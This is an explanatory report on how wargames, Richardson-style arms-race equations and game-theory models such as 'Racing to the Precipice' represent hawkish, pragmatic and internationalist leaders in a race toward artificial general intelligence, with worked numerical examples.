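# How simulations of an AI arms race represent hawkish, pragmatic and internationalist leaders

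## The three leader types and the ways a game can contain them

An AI race is a contest in which states or firms gain by reaching advanced artificial intelligence first, and can move faster by taking less care. The prize is usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do most or all human cognitive work. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the American research institute RAND, says the winner might gain influence over technical standards, new markets, geopolitical leverage and military advantage. It also describes the risks that nobody will control the AGI, that non-experts will use it to build weapons of mass destruction, and that instability between great powers will end in war.

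Researchers study AI arms races with wargames, tabletop exercises and computer simulations, and designers must decide how national leaders behave in them. Many designers give each leader a type, a group of settings that determines how the leader tends to act. A hawk sees rivals as hostile, relies on strength and puts speed before safety. A pragmatist responds to how rivals act and cooperates when the terms are favorable. An internationalist seeks joint rules and accepts some national losses to get them.

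No published simulation of an AI race appears to use these three labels together; they are shorthand for settings that have other names. The closest match is in *Agent Models of Political Interactions* (2008), which is not about AI races. It describes a computer model of three states, one focused on national security, one on trade and one on a mixture of the two. The states can build arms, form simple alliances, pay tribute to stronger states or plunder weaker ones. The match is loose because a state focused on trade need not want common rules, and a state with mixed aims need not respond to what its rivals do.

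### A choice between speed and safety

In Abraham and colleagues' model, the leaders of two rival countries each choose between a baseline pace for their national AGI programme and an accelerated pace that shifts resources away from reducing risk. The country that reaches AGI first receives a payoff *A*, and the other receives a payoff *B* because it can adopt the technology later. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of winning. If only one accelerates, the slower country wins with probability *x*, which is less than one half. If either accelerates, both lose an amount *c*, which represents the shared danger of a riskier AGI.

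Some invented figures make the choice concrete. Let *A* be 100, *B* be 20 and *x* be 0.3. The president's expected payoffs are then:

| | Rival keeps to baseline | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| President keeps to baseline | 60 | 44 − *c* |
| President accelerates | 76 − *c* | 60 − *c* |

If *c* is 10, acceleration yields more whether the rival shows restraint (66 against 60) or accelerates (50 against 34). The same holds for the rival, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma in which both accelerate and get 50 each, although mutual restraint would have given them 60 each. If *c* is 25, restraint is the best response to restraint (60 against 51), but acceleration is still the best response to acceleration (35 against 19). The game is then a coordination problem, because mutual restraint and mutual acceleration are both stable once reached. It changes from one type to the other when *c* equals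 (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*), which is 16 with these figures.

Two presidents in the same position can choose differently because one thinks the danger is 10 and the other thinks it is 25. A leader's type affects the choice through this estimate of the danger.

### Wargames, tabletop exercises and computer simulations

A wargame is a structured exercise in which players make decisions for the sides in a conflict or contest and see the consequences. In *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play*, Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox (2020) trace the form to Prussia in the late eighteenth century, when two teams fought over a territory on a board. Later games covered diplomacy, nuclear escalation and cyber operations. Avin and colleagues' game about the future of AI runs for four to eight turns, each representing one or two years. The players negotiate and take private and public actions, and then a facilitator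 tells them how the world has changed.

Two recent RAND games deal with AGI and rivalry between states. *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) describes Breakwater, a game about when one competitor might use cyberattacks or military force to slow the other. *Insights from the Development and Play of Tsunami* (2025) describes Tsunami, a game about how national leaders make decisions while their societies absorb AGI under economic, military and cultural strain.

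A tabletop exercise is usually shorter and looser. Participants talk through a response to a scenario, often with no opponent who moves in reply. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on the "Day After AGI" exercises, in which a simulated National Security Advisor leads a discussion of an acute crisis for American national or economic security. Girven, writing about the same RAND programme, counts 52 two-hour sessions across nine scenarios, totalling more than 1,400 player hours.

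In a computer simulation, a program applies the rules and chooses every side's moves. It can repeat a race thousands of times with one setting changed, which no group of officials would do. Simulations have become hard to distinguish from wargames since language models began replacing human players. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models play opposing leaders in a nuclear crisis.

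The number of times a game is run matters for any claim about leader types, because if a game with a hawkish president ends in war once, the cause may have been the president, the scenario, the dice or the player. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, published in the magazine War on the Rocks, League and Dawson (2026) distinguish analytic wargames from games for teaching or exploration. As in a scientific experiment, the designers of an analytic wargame control the variables, run the game often enough for statistics and test a stated hypothesis. Most of the AGI exercises above are exploratory, so they are good for finding possibilities nobody had thought of but provide only weak evidence that one type of leader produces one kind of result.

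### How the three types differ in play

The leader types differ in three settings. Threat perception is how strongly a leader reacts to a rival's capability or progress. Diplomatic posture is how willing a leader is at the start to negotiate, trust and keep agreements. Safety investment is the share of effort that goes into making AI safe rather than making it more capable or finishing it sooner.

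If intelligence reports show that a rival has doubled the computing power behind its largest AI project, the hawk takes this as a bid for dominance and moves engineers from safety testing to development. The pragmatist first wants to know whether the rival has broken an understanding, matches the increase if it has, and offers to halt if the rival halts. The internationalist keeps the safety budget unchanged and proposes inspections for both countries, knowing that this may reduce their own country's lead.

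A simulation may fail to distinguish the three leader types if it tests them against only one kind of opponent. A hawk and a pragmatist can make the same moves against a rival that never slows down. An observer can tell them apart only when the rival shows restraint, because the pragmatist then eases off while the hawk exploits the opening. A pragmatist and an internationalist are hard to tell apart against a cooperative rival, since both cooperate. Their behavior differs when one side has to cooperate first or keep to an agreement that no longer benefits it.

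### Roots in research on foreign policy

The three types simplify the positions in an old argument about how states should treat an adversary whose intentions they cannot see. In a 1978 article, the American political scientist Robert Jervis gave the best-known account of the security dilemma, in which the steps a state takes to make itself safer often make other states less safe. In Abraham and colleagues' summary, the dilemma is sharpest when nobody can tell offensive from defensive capabilities, because uncertainty then pushes every side to escalate for fear of being exploited. Advanced AI fits that description fairly well, since a data centre looks much the same from outside whether its owner plans to defend networks or to attack them.

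Jervis had already set out two opposed views of such rivalries in his 1976 book *Perception and Misperception in International Politics*. In the deterrence model, the adversary is an aggressor who probes for weakness, so concessions invite further demands and firmness keeps the peace. The standard example is the appeasement of Hitler in the 1930s. In the spiral model, neither side wants a war, but each mistakes the other's defensive measures for aggression and responds in kind. Firmness then increases the fear it is meant to reduce, and reassurance is the remedy. The standard example is the lead-up to the First World War.

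The deterrence and spiral models imply opposite policies, and the policy implied by each is a fatal mistake under the other. Which model applies depends largely on what the adversary wants, which is hard for a leader to find out. A hawk is a leader who has settled on the deterrence model, while an internationalist leans towards the spiral model. A pragmatist treats the question as open and uses the rival's behaviour as evidence. In a game, the hawk's policy will look wise or disastrous depending on what intentions the designer chooses to give the rival.

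It is tempting to put the types on one line, with the hawk at one end, the internationalist at the other and the pragmatist in between. Eugene Wittkopf's research on American public opinion, which he drew together in *Faces of Internationalism* (1990), gives a reason to resist. From surveys of the 1970s and 1980s he found that attitudes to foreign affairs fell along two separate scales. Militant internationalism is support for using military strength and force abroad. Cooperative internationalism is support for working with other countries through diplomacy, aid and international institutions. A person can be high or low on both, which makes four groups:

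| | Low militant internationalism | High militant internationalism |
|---|---|---|
| High cooperative internationalism | Accommodationists | Internationalists |
| Low cooperative internationalism | Isolationists | Hardliners |

A president who puts the national AI programme under military guard and speeds it up while pressing for an inspection treaty is high on both scales, and one who wants neither the arms nor the treaty is low on both. A single scale from hawk to dove would place both presidents in the middle, even though they would play an AI race very differently.

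Wittkopf's hardliners correspond to the hawk. The internationalist leader is closest to Wittkopf's accommodationists, since he reserved the word "internationalist" for people who score high on both scales. The pragmatist does not fit any cell in the table, because the scales measure which instruments a person favours, and a pragmatist is someone ready to change instruments when the rival's conduct changes. The scales are also based on survey answers, so applying them to a head of government's decisions in a crisis is an analogy from voters' opinions.

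The political psychologist Margaret Hermann developed leadership trait analysis, which infers a leader's character from speech, preferably from unscripted interview answers, since speechwriters have less influence on those. Coders or software count how often the speaker uses words that mark a trait, as a share of the occasions when they could have. The seven traits are belief in one's ability to control events, need for power, conceptual complexity (how far a person sees nuance and alternatives), self-confidence, focus on tasks rather than relationships, distrust of others, and bias in favour of one's own group.

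Hermann interprets the traits in combination. Leaders high in both distrust and in-group bias tend to see politics as a struggle with adversaries whom they must confront, which makes them close to the hawk type. Leaders low in both tend to take conflicts case by case and see room for cooperation. Conceptual complexity and self-confidence together affect whether a leader takes in new information, as a pragmatist must. Scoring seven traits separately, rather than using three labels, lets a game designer raise distrust without changing anything else, but it also creates a large number of combinations to test.

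### Five ways to put a leader into a game

The most compact way to represent a leader's type is with a number in the payoffs. In the presidential example above, a hawk could be a leader for whom the shared danger *c* is 10, and an internationalist could be one for whom it is 25. Other designers use enmity, which measures how much worse a player finds a rival's safe victory than its own. By changing only this kind of number, a designer can test how much the outcome depends on what leaders value or fear.

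Abraham and colleagues do not model types in this sense. They give both countries the same view of benefits and risks, and leave unequal payoffs and private information for further work. But their table shows what would happen if the two presidents differed. The hawk accelerates regardless. An internationalist who knows this compares 19 with 35 and accelerates too, because both countries will bear the shared harm anyway. The result is the same as with two hawks, so an observer who saw only the moves could not tell that one leader had wanted restraint.

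A second way is to give the leader a fixed strategy, a rule that turns the history of the game into the next move. "Always accelerate" makes a crude hawk. The method suits pragmatists best, since their choices are conditional by definition. Abraham and colleagues examine one conditional rule, the grim trigger, under which a country keeps to the baseline pace until the other accelerates, then accelerates for ever. In their analysis, the rule can hold two countries to restraint if AGI is unlikely to arrive in any one round and if mutual restraint pays better in the meantime than mutual acceleration. AGI ends the game, so the threat of later punishment deters a country only if the game will probably continue. Each country must also be able to detect the other's acceleration. Fixed strategies let a designer test which rules do well against which others, and whether cooperation survives among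 them.

Games with human players rely on a written brief. Avin and colleagues created eight roles for one version of their game, including the presidents of the United States and China, and gave players character sheets with key information. They ask players to pursue their role's goals within real-world constraints. A brief lets a designer test how people use an office and respond to its pressures, including through moves that the rules don't cover.

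There is some evidence that roles affect players' judgment. Avin and colleagues cite experiments by Cyert, March and Starbuck in which people with identical data made significantly different forecasts depending on the role they were playing. But players still bring their own ideas to a role. Most had at least some idea of what an American president cares about, while many knew little about the head of a technology company. Intelligence Rising, the role-play game behind *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), also depends on its players' ideas of the great powers.

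When a language model plays a leader, the brief becomes a persona prompt, a written description of the kind of leader to play. The designer can change a few words, keep everything else the same and rerun the game hundreds of times to test whether the description itself changes the choices. The effect can be very large. In the race experiments of *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), where the players are companies, when GPT-5.4-nano was in first or joint first place, it chose the unsafe option in 3.3% of its moves under the low band of personas and 99.3% under the high band.

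Such figures describe a model that is following an instruction. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), a study of language models in a dispute over Greenland, states that its measurements apply to each model under each role prompt, not to any state or real leader. A more detailed prompt does not guarantee a more lifelike leader either. In the exercise behind *Playing the Adversary* (2026), a report from the National Security Institute at George Mason University, an AI system played Russia using structured prompts and a weighted model of Russian priorities. It kept up effective pressure on the human players, but it tended towards highly rational conduct that could understate the role of a leader's psychology and the volatility of politics. This is a problem for simulating hawks, who may differ from other leaders mainly in reading too much into a rival's moves.

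The fifth way is to make the leader a starting condition. In *No Man's Land*, a game from the venture capital firm Lux Capital, players begin in a country that has elected a television comedian who promised to replace all government employees with AI and then dismiss himself. A game about an AI race could similarly begin with a change of government from an internationalist to a hawk. Designers can use such starting conditions to test how much depends on who holds office when a crisis comes, provided they also run the same game with a different leader.

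## How threat perception, diplomacy and safety spending are tied together in one leader

A designer who gives a leader settings for threat perception, diplomatic posture and safety investment must also decide whether the three can vary independently. A rule that makes one setting depend on another is called a coupling. A designer who assumes that hawks spend little on safety may build a coupling into the game without writing it down. One of the earliest mathematical models of arms races is simple enough to show how a coupling affects the results.

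### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson (1881–1953) was a Quaker physicist known for his mathematics of weather and turbulence. He began to describe the causes of war in equations while serving with an ambulance unit in the First World War. The work reached a wide audience only in 1960, after his death, with the book *Arms and Insecurity*. His model has one equation for each of two rival states, whose levels of arms are *x*₁ and *x*₂:

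rate of change of *x*₁ = *k*₁*x*₂ − *a*₁*x*₁ + *g*₁

rate of change of *x*₂ = *k*₂*x*₁ − *a*₂*x*₂ + *g*₂

The first term pushes a state to arm in proportion to its rival's arms, the second restrains it in proportion to its own, and the third is a constant push, regardless of either side's arms. *The impact of hostility on the stability of an arms race model*, a mathematical paper on the same equations, describes *k* as mutual fear and *a* as an internal brake. In a simulated leader, *k* can stand for threat perception, *a* for the cost of the effort and *g* for diplomatic posture. A positive *g* represents a standing grievance, and a negative *g* represents contentment with the rival. This covers only part of diplomatic posture, because leaders in the model cannot make, keep or break agreements.

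Richardson called the equations "a description of what people would do if they did not stop to think". That makes them well suited to representing leader types. The leaders in the previous section's payoff table compare what restraint and acceleration would bring them, whereas a leader in Richardson's model acts on a disposition.

The economist Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, notes that Richardson never specified what *x* measures. Later researchers have used it for military budgets, warships, warheads and even hostility. It can also stand for the effort a state puts into AI capability, but that effort is not always part of an arms race. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a literature review, reports that scholars tend to agree that AI competition as a whole is not an arms race, mainly because AI is a general-purpose technology and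 not a weapon, although it could include an arms race in military applications. A state may expand its AI effort for commercial reasons unrelated to a rival, and the equations include all such reasons in *g*, where they look like a grievance.

Each state's effort stops changing when the push equals the brake. If *a* is 1 for both states, this happens when *x*₁ = *k*₁*x*₂ + *g*₁ and *x*₂ = *k*₂*x*₁ + *g*₂. Putting the second expression into the first gives *x*₁ = *k*₁(*k*₂*x*₁ + *g*₂) + *g*₁, and collecting the *x*₁ terms gives the equilibrium:

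*x*₁ = (*g*₁ + *k*₁*g*₂) / (1 − *k*₁*k*₂)

The equilibrium is stable only if *k*₁*k*₂ is less than 1. Suppose the first state adds one unit of effort. The second responds with *k*₂ units, and the first responds to that with *k*₁*k*₂ units. If this response is smaller than the original unit, later responses shrink toward zero, but if it is larger, they keep growing and both states' efforts increase without limit. Stability therefore depends on both leaders' values of *k*. A leader with a *k* of 1.2 reaches a stable balance with a rival whose *k* is 0.5, because the product is 0.6, but not with one whose *k* is 0.9, because the product is 1.08.

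Keeping *k* and *g* apart also lets the model represent the security dilemma, in which two leaders can race though neither has a grievance. The word "hawk" tends to hide this case. If each leader has a *k* of 1.2 and a *g* of −0.1, each is content with the other but very jumpy. Their balance point of 0.5 each is unstable. If both start below it, they wind down to zero, but if both start above it, they race without limit. *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology*, a set of university lecture notes, quotes Richardson's conclusion from this case that much of what people blame on aggressive intentions is really defensiveness. In his terms, people see a large *x* and infer a large *g* when the cause is a large *k*.

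The evidence that real states follow the equations is weak. Richardson tested them on the defence budgets of France, Russia, Germany and Austria-Hungary, which together rose from £199.2 million in 1909 to £289.0 million in 1913. He assumed that the two alliances had the same settings, plotted each year's increase against the total and got four points close to a straight line. Its slope implied that *k* exceeded *a* by about 0.73 per year, which makes the race unstable. But Smith points out that budgets can also grow this way because of domestic pressures, or because both countries are responding to a third. Most surveys of later work find limited evidence for stable equations of this kind. India and Pakistan seemed to follow the equations from 1962 to 1997, but the pattern broke down at about the time both went nuclear. The equations are more useful for seeing how a leader's settings combine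 than for predicting what a government will spend.

### Three leaders in the same equations

Some made-up figures will serve for illustration. Let the hawk have a *k* of 0.9 and a *g* of 0.3, the pragmatist 0.5 and 0.1, and the internationalist 0.2 and 0.05, with *a* at 1 for everyone. The equilibrium formula then gives the effort of the leader named in each row:

| | Facing a hawk | Facing a pragmatist | Facing an internationalist |
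|---|---|---|---|
| Hawk | 3.00 | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| Pragmatist | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| Internationalist | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.06 |

With the same settings, the hawk puts about seven times as much effort into the race against another hawk as against an internationalist. A single hawk facing a calm rival causes a modest race, but a designer who tested only matched pairs would conclude that hawks cause enormous ones. *Agent Models of Political Interactions* similarly criticises modellers for assuming that opponents will tend to act alike, which fails when the two sides have different aims and means.

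Two hawks also take a long time to approach 3.00. Suppose both start from zero and on each turn set their effort to *k* times the rival's last effort, plus *g*. Each hawk's effort is then 0.30, 0.57, 0.81 and 1.03 over the first four turns, and 1.71 after eight, still not much more than halfway to 3.00. Two internationalists get within 1% of their final level in three turns. A short game will therefore understate the difference between a pair of hawks and any other pair.

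Smith mentions that three states can be unstable together even when every pair of them is stable. Two pragmatists, for example, settle at an effort of 0.20 each. If there are three, and each responds to the combined effort of the other two, the push from the rivals exactly cancels the brake, and the grievance of 0.1 drives effort up forever. A designer who calibrates the leaders in a two-country race and then adds a third country may therefore get a runaway race without making any leader more hawkish.

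The outcome also depends on what a leader reacts to. Richardson considered a version of his model in which each state responds to the gap between the rival's arms and its own. He associated this version with rivalry, whereas the original expressed fear. In the gap version, two hawks with the same settings settle at 0.30 each, a tenth of the earlier result, because once their arms are equal the gap is zero and only the grievance remains. Richardson thought this version inadequate on its own because it is always stable, and arms races do occur. For a game about AI, "the hawk has high threat perception" is therefore an incomplete instruction. The designer still has to specify whether the hawk fears a capable rival or only a rival who is ahead.

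### Adding safety to the race

Richardson's equations contain no safety spending, so a designer has to add a rule for it. A simple one is:

safety share = *w* / (*w* + *x*)

Here *x* is the leader's racing effort from the table, and *w* is the weight the leader puts on avoiding accidents. If *w* is 1, each of two hawks spends 25% of the total on safety, since 1/(1 + 3) is a quarter. A hawk facing an internationalist spends 70%, and each of two internationalists spends 94%. The hawk's share falls only because threat perception and grievance, both its own and its rival's, increase *x*.

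The rule *w*/(*w* + *x*) assumes that the amount spent on safety never changes, so safety's share shrinks only because spending on racing grows. A designer might think it more realistic to fix the total, so that more spending on racing leaves less for safety. Safety's share falls in a tense race under both rules, but by different amounts. If the fixed total is 4, two hawks still spend 25% on safety, but a hawk facing an internationalist spends 89% instead of 70%.

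If both hawks instead have a *w* of 3, they fear each other and race exactly as much as before, but they also fear accidents, and each spends 50% on safety. Such a leader could consistently believe both that the rival is bent on dominance and that a badly built AGI could ruin the country that builds it. But in the usual picture of the hawk, including the one at the start of this report, speed comes before safety, so a simulation based on that picture excludes the safety-minded hawk from the start.

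The rule also works in only one direction, since racing effort affects safety but safety affects nobody's racing effort. The 50% hawks therefore frighten each other as much as the 25% hawks do. A designer could add a second coupling, in which visible safety work lowers the rival's threat perception. Even a small effect would matter between hawks. If one hawk's *k* falls from 0.9 to 0.8, the equilibrium drops from 3.0 each to about 2.0 for the hawk whose settings have not changed and 1.9 for the other. But a rival's safety work could just as plausibly be alarming, since it brings a usable AGI closer. The designer's choice may determine whether safety spending looks like a sacrifice or a way of calming the race.

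### What a single label hides

If each of the three settings can be low, medium or high, there are 27 possible leaders and 378 different pairings, including those between identical leaders. Three types make only six pairings, but using so few types limits what the results can show.

Suppose a designer runs two hawks and two internationalists and finds that the hawks race 48 times as hard. The hawks had both a higher *k* and a higher *g*, so the comparison cannot show which one was responsible. Statisticians call this confounding. With the equations in hand, it is easy to take the difference apart:

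| Settings of both leaders | Effort of each | Safety share with *w* = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Internationalist's *k* and *g* | 0.06 | 94% |
| Hawk's *k*, internationalist's *g* | 0.50 | 67% |
| Internationalist's *k*, hawk's *g* | 0.38 | 73% |
| Hawk's *k* and *g* | 3.00 | 25% |

High threat perception alone multiplies the effort by eight, and a strong grievance alone multiplies it by six, but most of the hawks' race comes from having the two together. Diplomacy that lowered two hawks' grievance to the internationalist's level would cut their effort from 3.00 to 0.50, even if their threat perception stayed the same. A designer who had run only the first and last rows could not know this when drawing advice from the simulation.

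The same problem affects safety spending if the designer follows the stereotypes and gives internationalists a high *w* and hawks a low one. Two hawks with a *w* of 1 spend 25% on safety, and two internationalists with a *w* of 3 spend 98%. Nearly all of this difference comes from the absence of a race, not from leaders caring more about safety, since internationalists with a *w* of 1 would still spend 94%. A higher *w* makes a large difference only among hawks, where it raises the share from 25% to 50%, but a design based on the stereotypes includes no hawks with a high *w*.

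Placing the three types on a single scale, where all the settings rise together, distorts the pragmatist most because it removes most of what distinguishes that type from the others. In the example above, the pragmatist's *k* and *g* lie between those of the other two leaders, which makes the pragmatist a milder hawk. But a leader who responds to the rival's conduct should have a high *k* (a strong response to whatever the rival does) and a low *g* (little hostility of their own). With a *k* of 0.9 and a *g* of 0.05, the pragmatist's effort is 0.12 against an internationalist and 1.68 against a hawk, a fourteenfold difference. The original pragmatist's effort varied only about threefold.

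Types are practical in games with people. A player can keep "you are a hawk" in mind through an afternoon of negotiation, but not three separate numbers, and an official who reads the results can follow six pairings. Playing all 378 pairings is not feasible. One session of each would take about seven times as many sessions as the 52 in RAND's "Day After AGI" programme, and a single session per pairing would prove little. The types may also be realistic. If leaders who distrust rivals usually dislike treaties and safety rules, the combinations that the types leave out would be rare.

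The reply that such leaders are rare is persuasive for a teaching game, but weaker for a simulation meant to show what causes a race, because a rare leader can still be the one in office. Most of the remedies take little work. A designer can keep the three types and add one leader who breaks the pattern, such as a safety-minded hawk, which raises the number of pairings from six to ten. Giving each setting two levels instead of three reduces the possible leaders from 27 to 8 and the pairings from 378 to 36, which a computer can easily run.

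Changing one setting at a time shows the effect of each but can miss their combined effect. In the table, raising *k* alone adds 0.44 to the effort of each internationalist and raising *g* alone adds 0.31. Someone who added these up would expect about 0.81 from two hawks, but the true figure is 3.00. So at least some runs have to change several settings at once.

A sensitivity test measures how much the result changes when a setting changes slightly, which is important near the edge of stability. If both hawks' *k* rises from 0.90 to 0.95, their effort doubles to 6.0. The same increase for two internationalists raises their effort from 0.063 to 0.067. Nobody can measure a president's threat perception to within 0.05, so there is very little support for any claim about the exact size of a race between hawks. The claim that two hawks race harder than two internationalists holds across a wide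 range of settings.

Designers can also let the settings change during play. *Effect of Grievance on the Dynamics of Arms Race* replaces Richardson's constant grievance with one that depends on how the two nations have perceived each other in the past. Part of this memory fades with time, and the rest continues to shape relations. Faria and Martynyuk (2026), in *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries*, let threat, cost and hostility vary over time. Hostility also depends on the level of arms, up to a ceiling, on the view that even hatred has a limit. In their analysis, what happens after the balance fails can depend on how hostility grows when arsenals are already large. If its growth slows, the two countries may settle into repeated cycles of build-up and détente, but if it accelerates, a small shock can start an uncontrolled escalation.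 A leader with fixed settings cannot show either pattern of hostility. However, a hawk whose grievance fades after a few quiet turns is no longer the same leader, so the designer must record the settings on every turn to know which leader produced the result.

### A published example: the race for autonomous weapons

Wilmes (2023) built a much larger descendant of Richardson's model for *Modelling a Race for Autonomy*, a Delft University of Technology master's thesis written at and published by the Dutch research institute TNO. The thesis concerns drones and other military systems that need little human control. The model has two fictitious nations, a dominant nation A and a rising nation B, rather than hawks or internationalists. The nations' settings include how fast they react to each other and how much human control they demand over their weapons.

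In the model, each nation estimates how many autonomous systems the other has, decides by what margin it wants to be superior, compares the resulting target with its own stock and orders the difference. The desired margin depends on the quality of the systems and on the two sides' personnel and other forces. If the available money does not cover the order, the nation raises its defence budget.

Several settings represent threat perception. Wilmes measures a nation's reactivity by how long it takes to change its desired margin of superiority, which ranges from 0.7 to 2 years. A nation also takes three to nine months to perceive the other's systems. Separate factors for sensitivity to the rival's production and for bias in estimating the rival's stock range from 0.75 to 1.25, so a nation can misjudge its opponent by up to a quarter in either direction.

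The simulation represents ethical standards through staffing, on the assumption that a nation with higher standards keeps more people in control of its weapons and must pay for them. Nation A needs between 0.5 and 10 operators for each autonomous system and trains them for one to five years. Nation B needs between 0.01 and 2 and trains them for one or two years. A also starts with a larger economy, $2 trillion to $20 trillion against $0.8 trillion to $2 trillion for B, and a head start in technology, but B's economy usually grows faster.

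Wilmes ran the model 5,000 times, each time simulating 30 years. Each run used a different combination of settings, chosen by Latin hypercube sampling, which spreads the runs evenly over the range of every setting. She counted a run as an arms race if either nation's defence spending, as a share of its economy, rose by more than 50% within five years. About 40% of the runs met that test, and in 79% of these both nations were racing.

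Races were more common when both nations reacted quickly. Wilmes used an algorithm that searches for the settings typical of a chosen outcome. For races, it found short reaction times for both A and B, weak initial forces, and a slight tendency for B to overestimate its rival. These settings described only about a quarter of the races, so Wilmes also compared the average settings of runs with and without a race, and again found shorter reaction times in the runs with one. She suggests that a third party could reduce arms races by easing tensions so that the nations become less reactive. Because the sampling varied reaction time separately from wealth, technology and staffing, this result avoids the confounding that occurs when a hawkish leader's traits all change together.

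The comparison between the two nations makes it hard to separate the effects of wealth, autonomy and staffing. A never starts out poorer than B or behind it in autonomy, and by the stated ranges it would need fewer operators per system than B in only about 6% of runs. Few runs therefore show what happens when the nation that starts out poorer and less advanced insists on more human control. Wilmes reports that B won most of the races, although A won half of the runs without a race, but this result reflects all of these settings together. She did find that A needed even more operators than usual in the races it lost, which suggests that staffing has a separate effect.

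That effect follows from how the model represents ethics. Operators cost money that could have bought machines, and a larger force makes the rival feel less secure. The nation with the highest number of systems multiplied by their effectiveness wins. Human control adds nothing to this score, and no weapon in the model ever has an accident or attacks the wrong target, so high standards can only be a handicap. Wilmes suggests that A might sometimes do better to accept less human control. In a model where autonomous weapons sometimes failed, more human control could be the better choice, just as the safety-minded hawk only makes sense in a game where accidents matter.

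Wilmes also left out diplomatic channels, so a nation that feels threatened can respond only by arming, or by restricting or sabotaging its rival in the runs that allow it. She models grievance as a constant bias in a nation's estimates of its rival, and notes that a real bias would change over time, as American fears of a "missile gap" did in the Cold War. She also interprets short reaction times as a possible sign of grievance. In Richardson's terms, this conflates *k* and *g*, so a nation that responds fast out of fear cannot be distinguished from one that responds fast out of resentment.

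She acknowledges that her numbers are rough. Many of the ranges are estimates, and all the experts she interviewed worked in Dutch defence and security. In two thirds of the races, at least one nation spent more than 46% of its economy on defence, which she considers extreme. She uses the model to find the conditions in which races begin, and does not offer these figures as predictions.

The result on reaction time should also be read with caution, because Faria and Martynyuk appear to reach the opposite conclusion. In their version of Richardson's equations, states respond after a delay, and the balance fails once that delay passes a critical length, even if both sides want peace. When *a* is 1, the critical delay is π/(2(1 + √(*k*₁*k*₂))). This gives 0.83 time units for the two hawks in the earlier example and 1.31 for the two internationalists, so leaders who fear each other more must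 respond sooner to keep the balance.

Wilmes counted sharp rises in spending, while Faria and Martynyuk asked whether a balance stays stable. A slow nation may go uncounted in Wilmes's results only because it spreads the same build-up over more than five years. In Faria and Martynyuk's model, states also respond late to their own burden, and this delay can destabilise the balance. If they were late only in responding to the rival's arms, no delay could upset a balance that was stable without it. A designer who wants a less reactive leader can lower *k*, so that the leader responds less, or lengthen the delay, so that the leader responds later. In Richardson's model, lowering *k* always reduces the race between two aggrieved leaders who have a stable balance, while lengthening the delay leaves the balance point where it was and can make it unstable.

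## Game-theory models: leaders as payoffs and beliefs

In game theory, unlike in Richardson's equations, each player compares the likely results of its options and expects the rival to do the same. Numbers in that comparison represent a leader's outlook, such as how bad the leader thinks a rival victory would be or how likely the leader thinks the rival is to show restraint. A solution to each model below is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only its own choice.

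### Enmity in *Racing to the Precipice*

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out a simple model that much later work builds on. Its players are teams of AI developers, which can also stand for countries. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, capability minus safety, builds the AI first. That AI works safely with probability equal to the winning team's *s* and otherwise causes a disaster, whatever safety levels the other teams chose.

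A team receives 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI succeeds, where *e* is enmity. At 0, the team does not mind who succeeds, and at 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues leave out values above 1, which would describe a team that prefers disaster to a rival's success.

Suppose there are two teams with full enmity, µ is 0.5, and neither team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Both have set safety at 0.5, and one considers cutting it by 0.01. The cut raises its chance of winning by 0.01/µ, or two percentage points. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*, or 0.5, so the gain is 0.01. The cost is an extra 0.01 chance of disaster in the half of cases where the team would have won anyway, which comes to 0.005. The cut therefore pays. The rival reasons the same way, and both keep cutting until safety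 reaches 0.25, where gain and cost are equal. For *n* teams, the stopping point is:

*s* = µ / (*en*), or 1 if that is smaller

At full enmity, the chance of disaster is 75%. With an enmity of 0.5, the two teams settle at a safety level of 0.5 and the chance is 50%. With an enmity of 0.25, they take full precautions and the chance is zero.

All the teams in the paper have the same enmity, so a hawk never meets an internationalist, but the same reasoning applies to teams with different enmities. If a hawk has an enmity of 1 and an internationalist 0.25, the hawk sets its safety at about 0.42 and the internationalist at about 0.52. The hawk wins two races in three, and the chance of disaster is 55%, compared with zero for two internationalists and 75% for two hawks. In the Richardson example, a lone hawk facing a calm rival caused only a modest race. Here, one hawk creates most of the risk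 that two would, because the internationalist has to cut safety to stay in contention.

More teams usually make disaster more likely. With an enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster from 50% to 80%. A team suffers from its own carelessness only if it wins, which happens one time in five when there are five teams, but cutting safety improves its chances of winning by as much as it does with two teams.

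The most surprising result concerns information. The paper's formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams when µ is 0.5:

| Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Both teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 83% | 83% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 0.25 | 0% | 73% | 42% |

Ignorance is the safest condition in every row, and Armstrong and colleagues found that this holds throughout their model. When both capabilities are known, the stronger team's lead limits how much safety it can choose without giving the weaker team a reason to overtake it. Suppose it leads by 0.1 and enmity is 0.5. If it sets safety at 0.4, the weaker team can overtake it by setting safety just under 0.3. The weaker team's payoff would then be almost 0.3, against 0.2 (0.4 × 0.5) if it let the stronger team win. The stronger team has to lower its safety to 0.2 before overtaking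 stops being worthwhile. When each team knows only its own capability, the danger comes from weak teams, which take more risks to make up for their weakness. Extra teams can then reduce the danger if µ is large, because the winner is less likely to be a weak team.

A designer who wants to show that diplomacy reduces risk will get very different results depending on what the teams know. Lowering enmity from 1 to 0.25 removes the danger completely if the teams know nothing, but reduces the danger only from 83% to 73% if each team knows its own strength.

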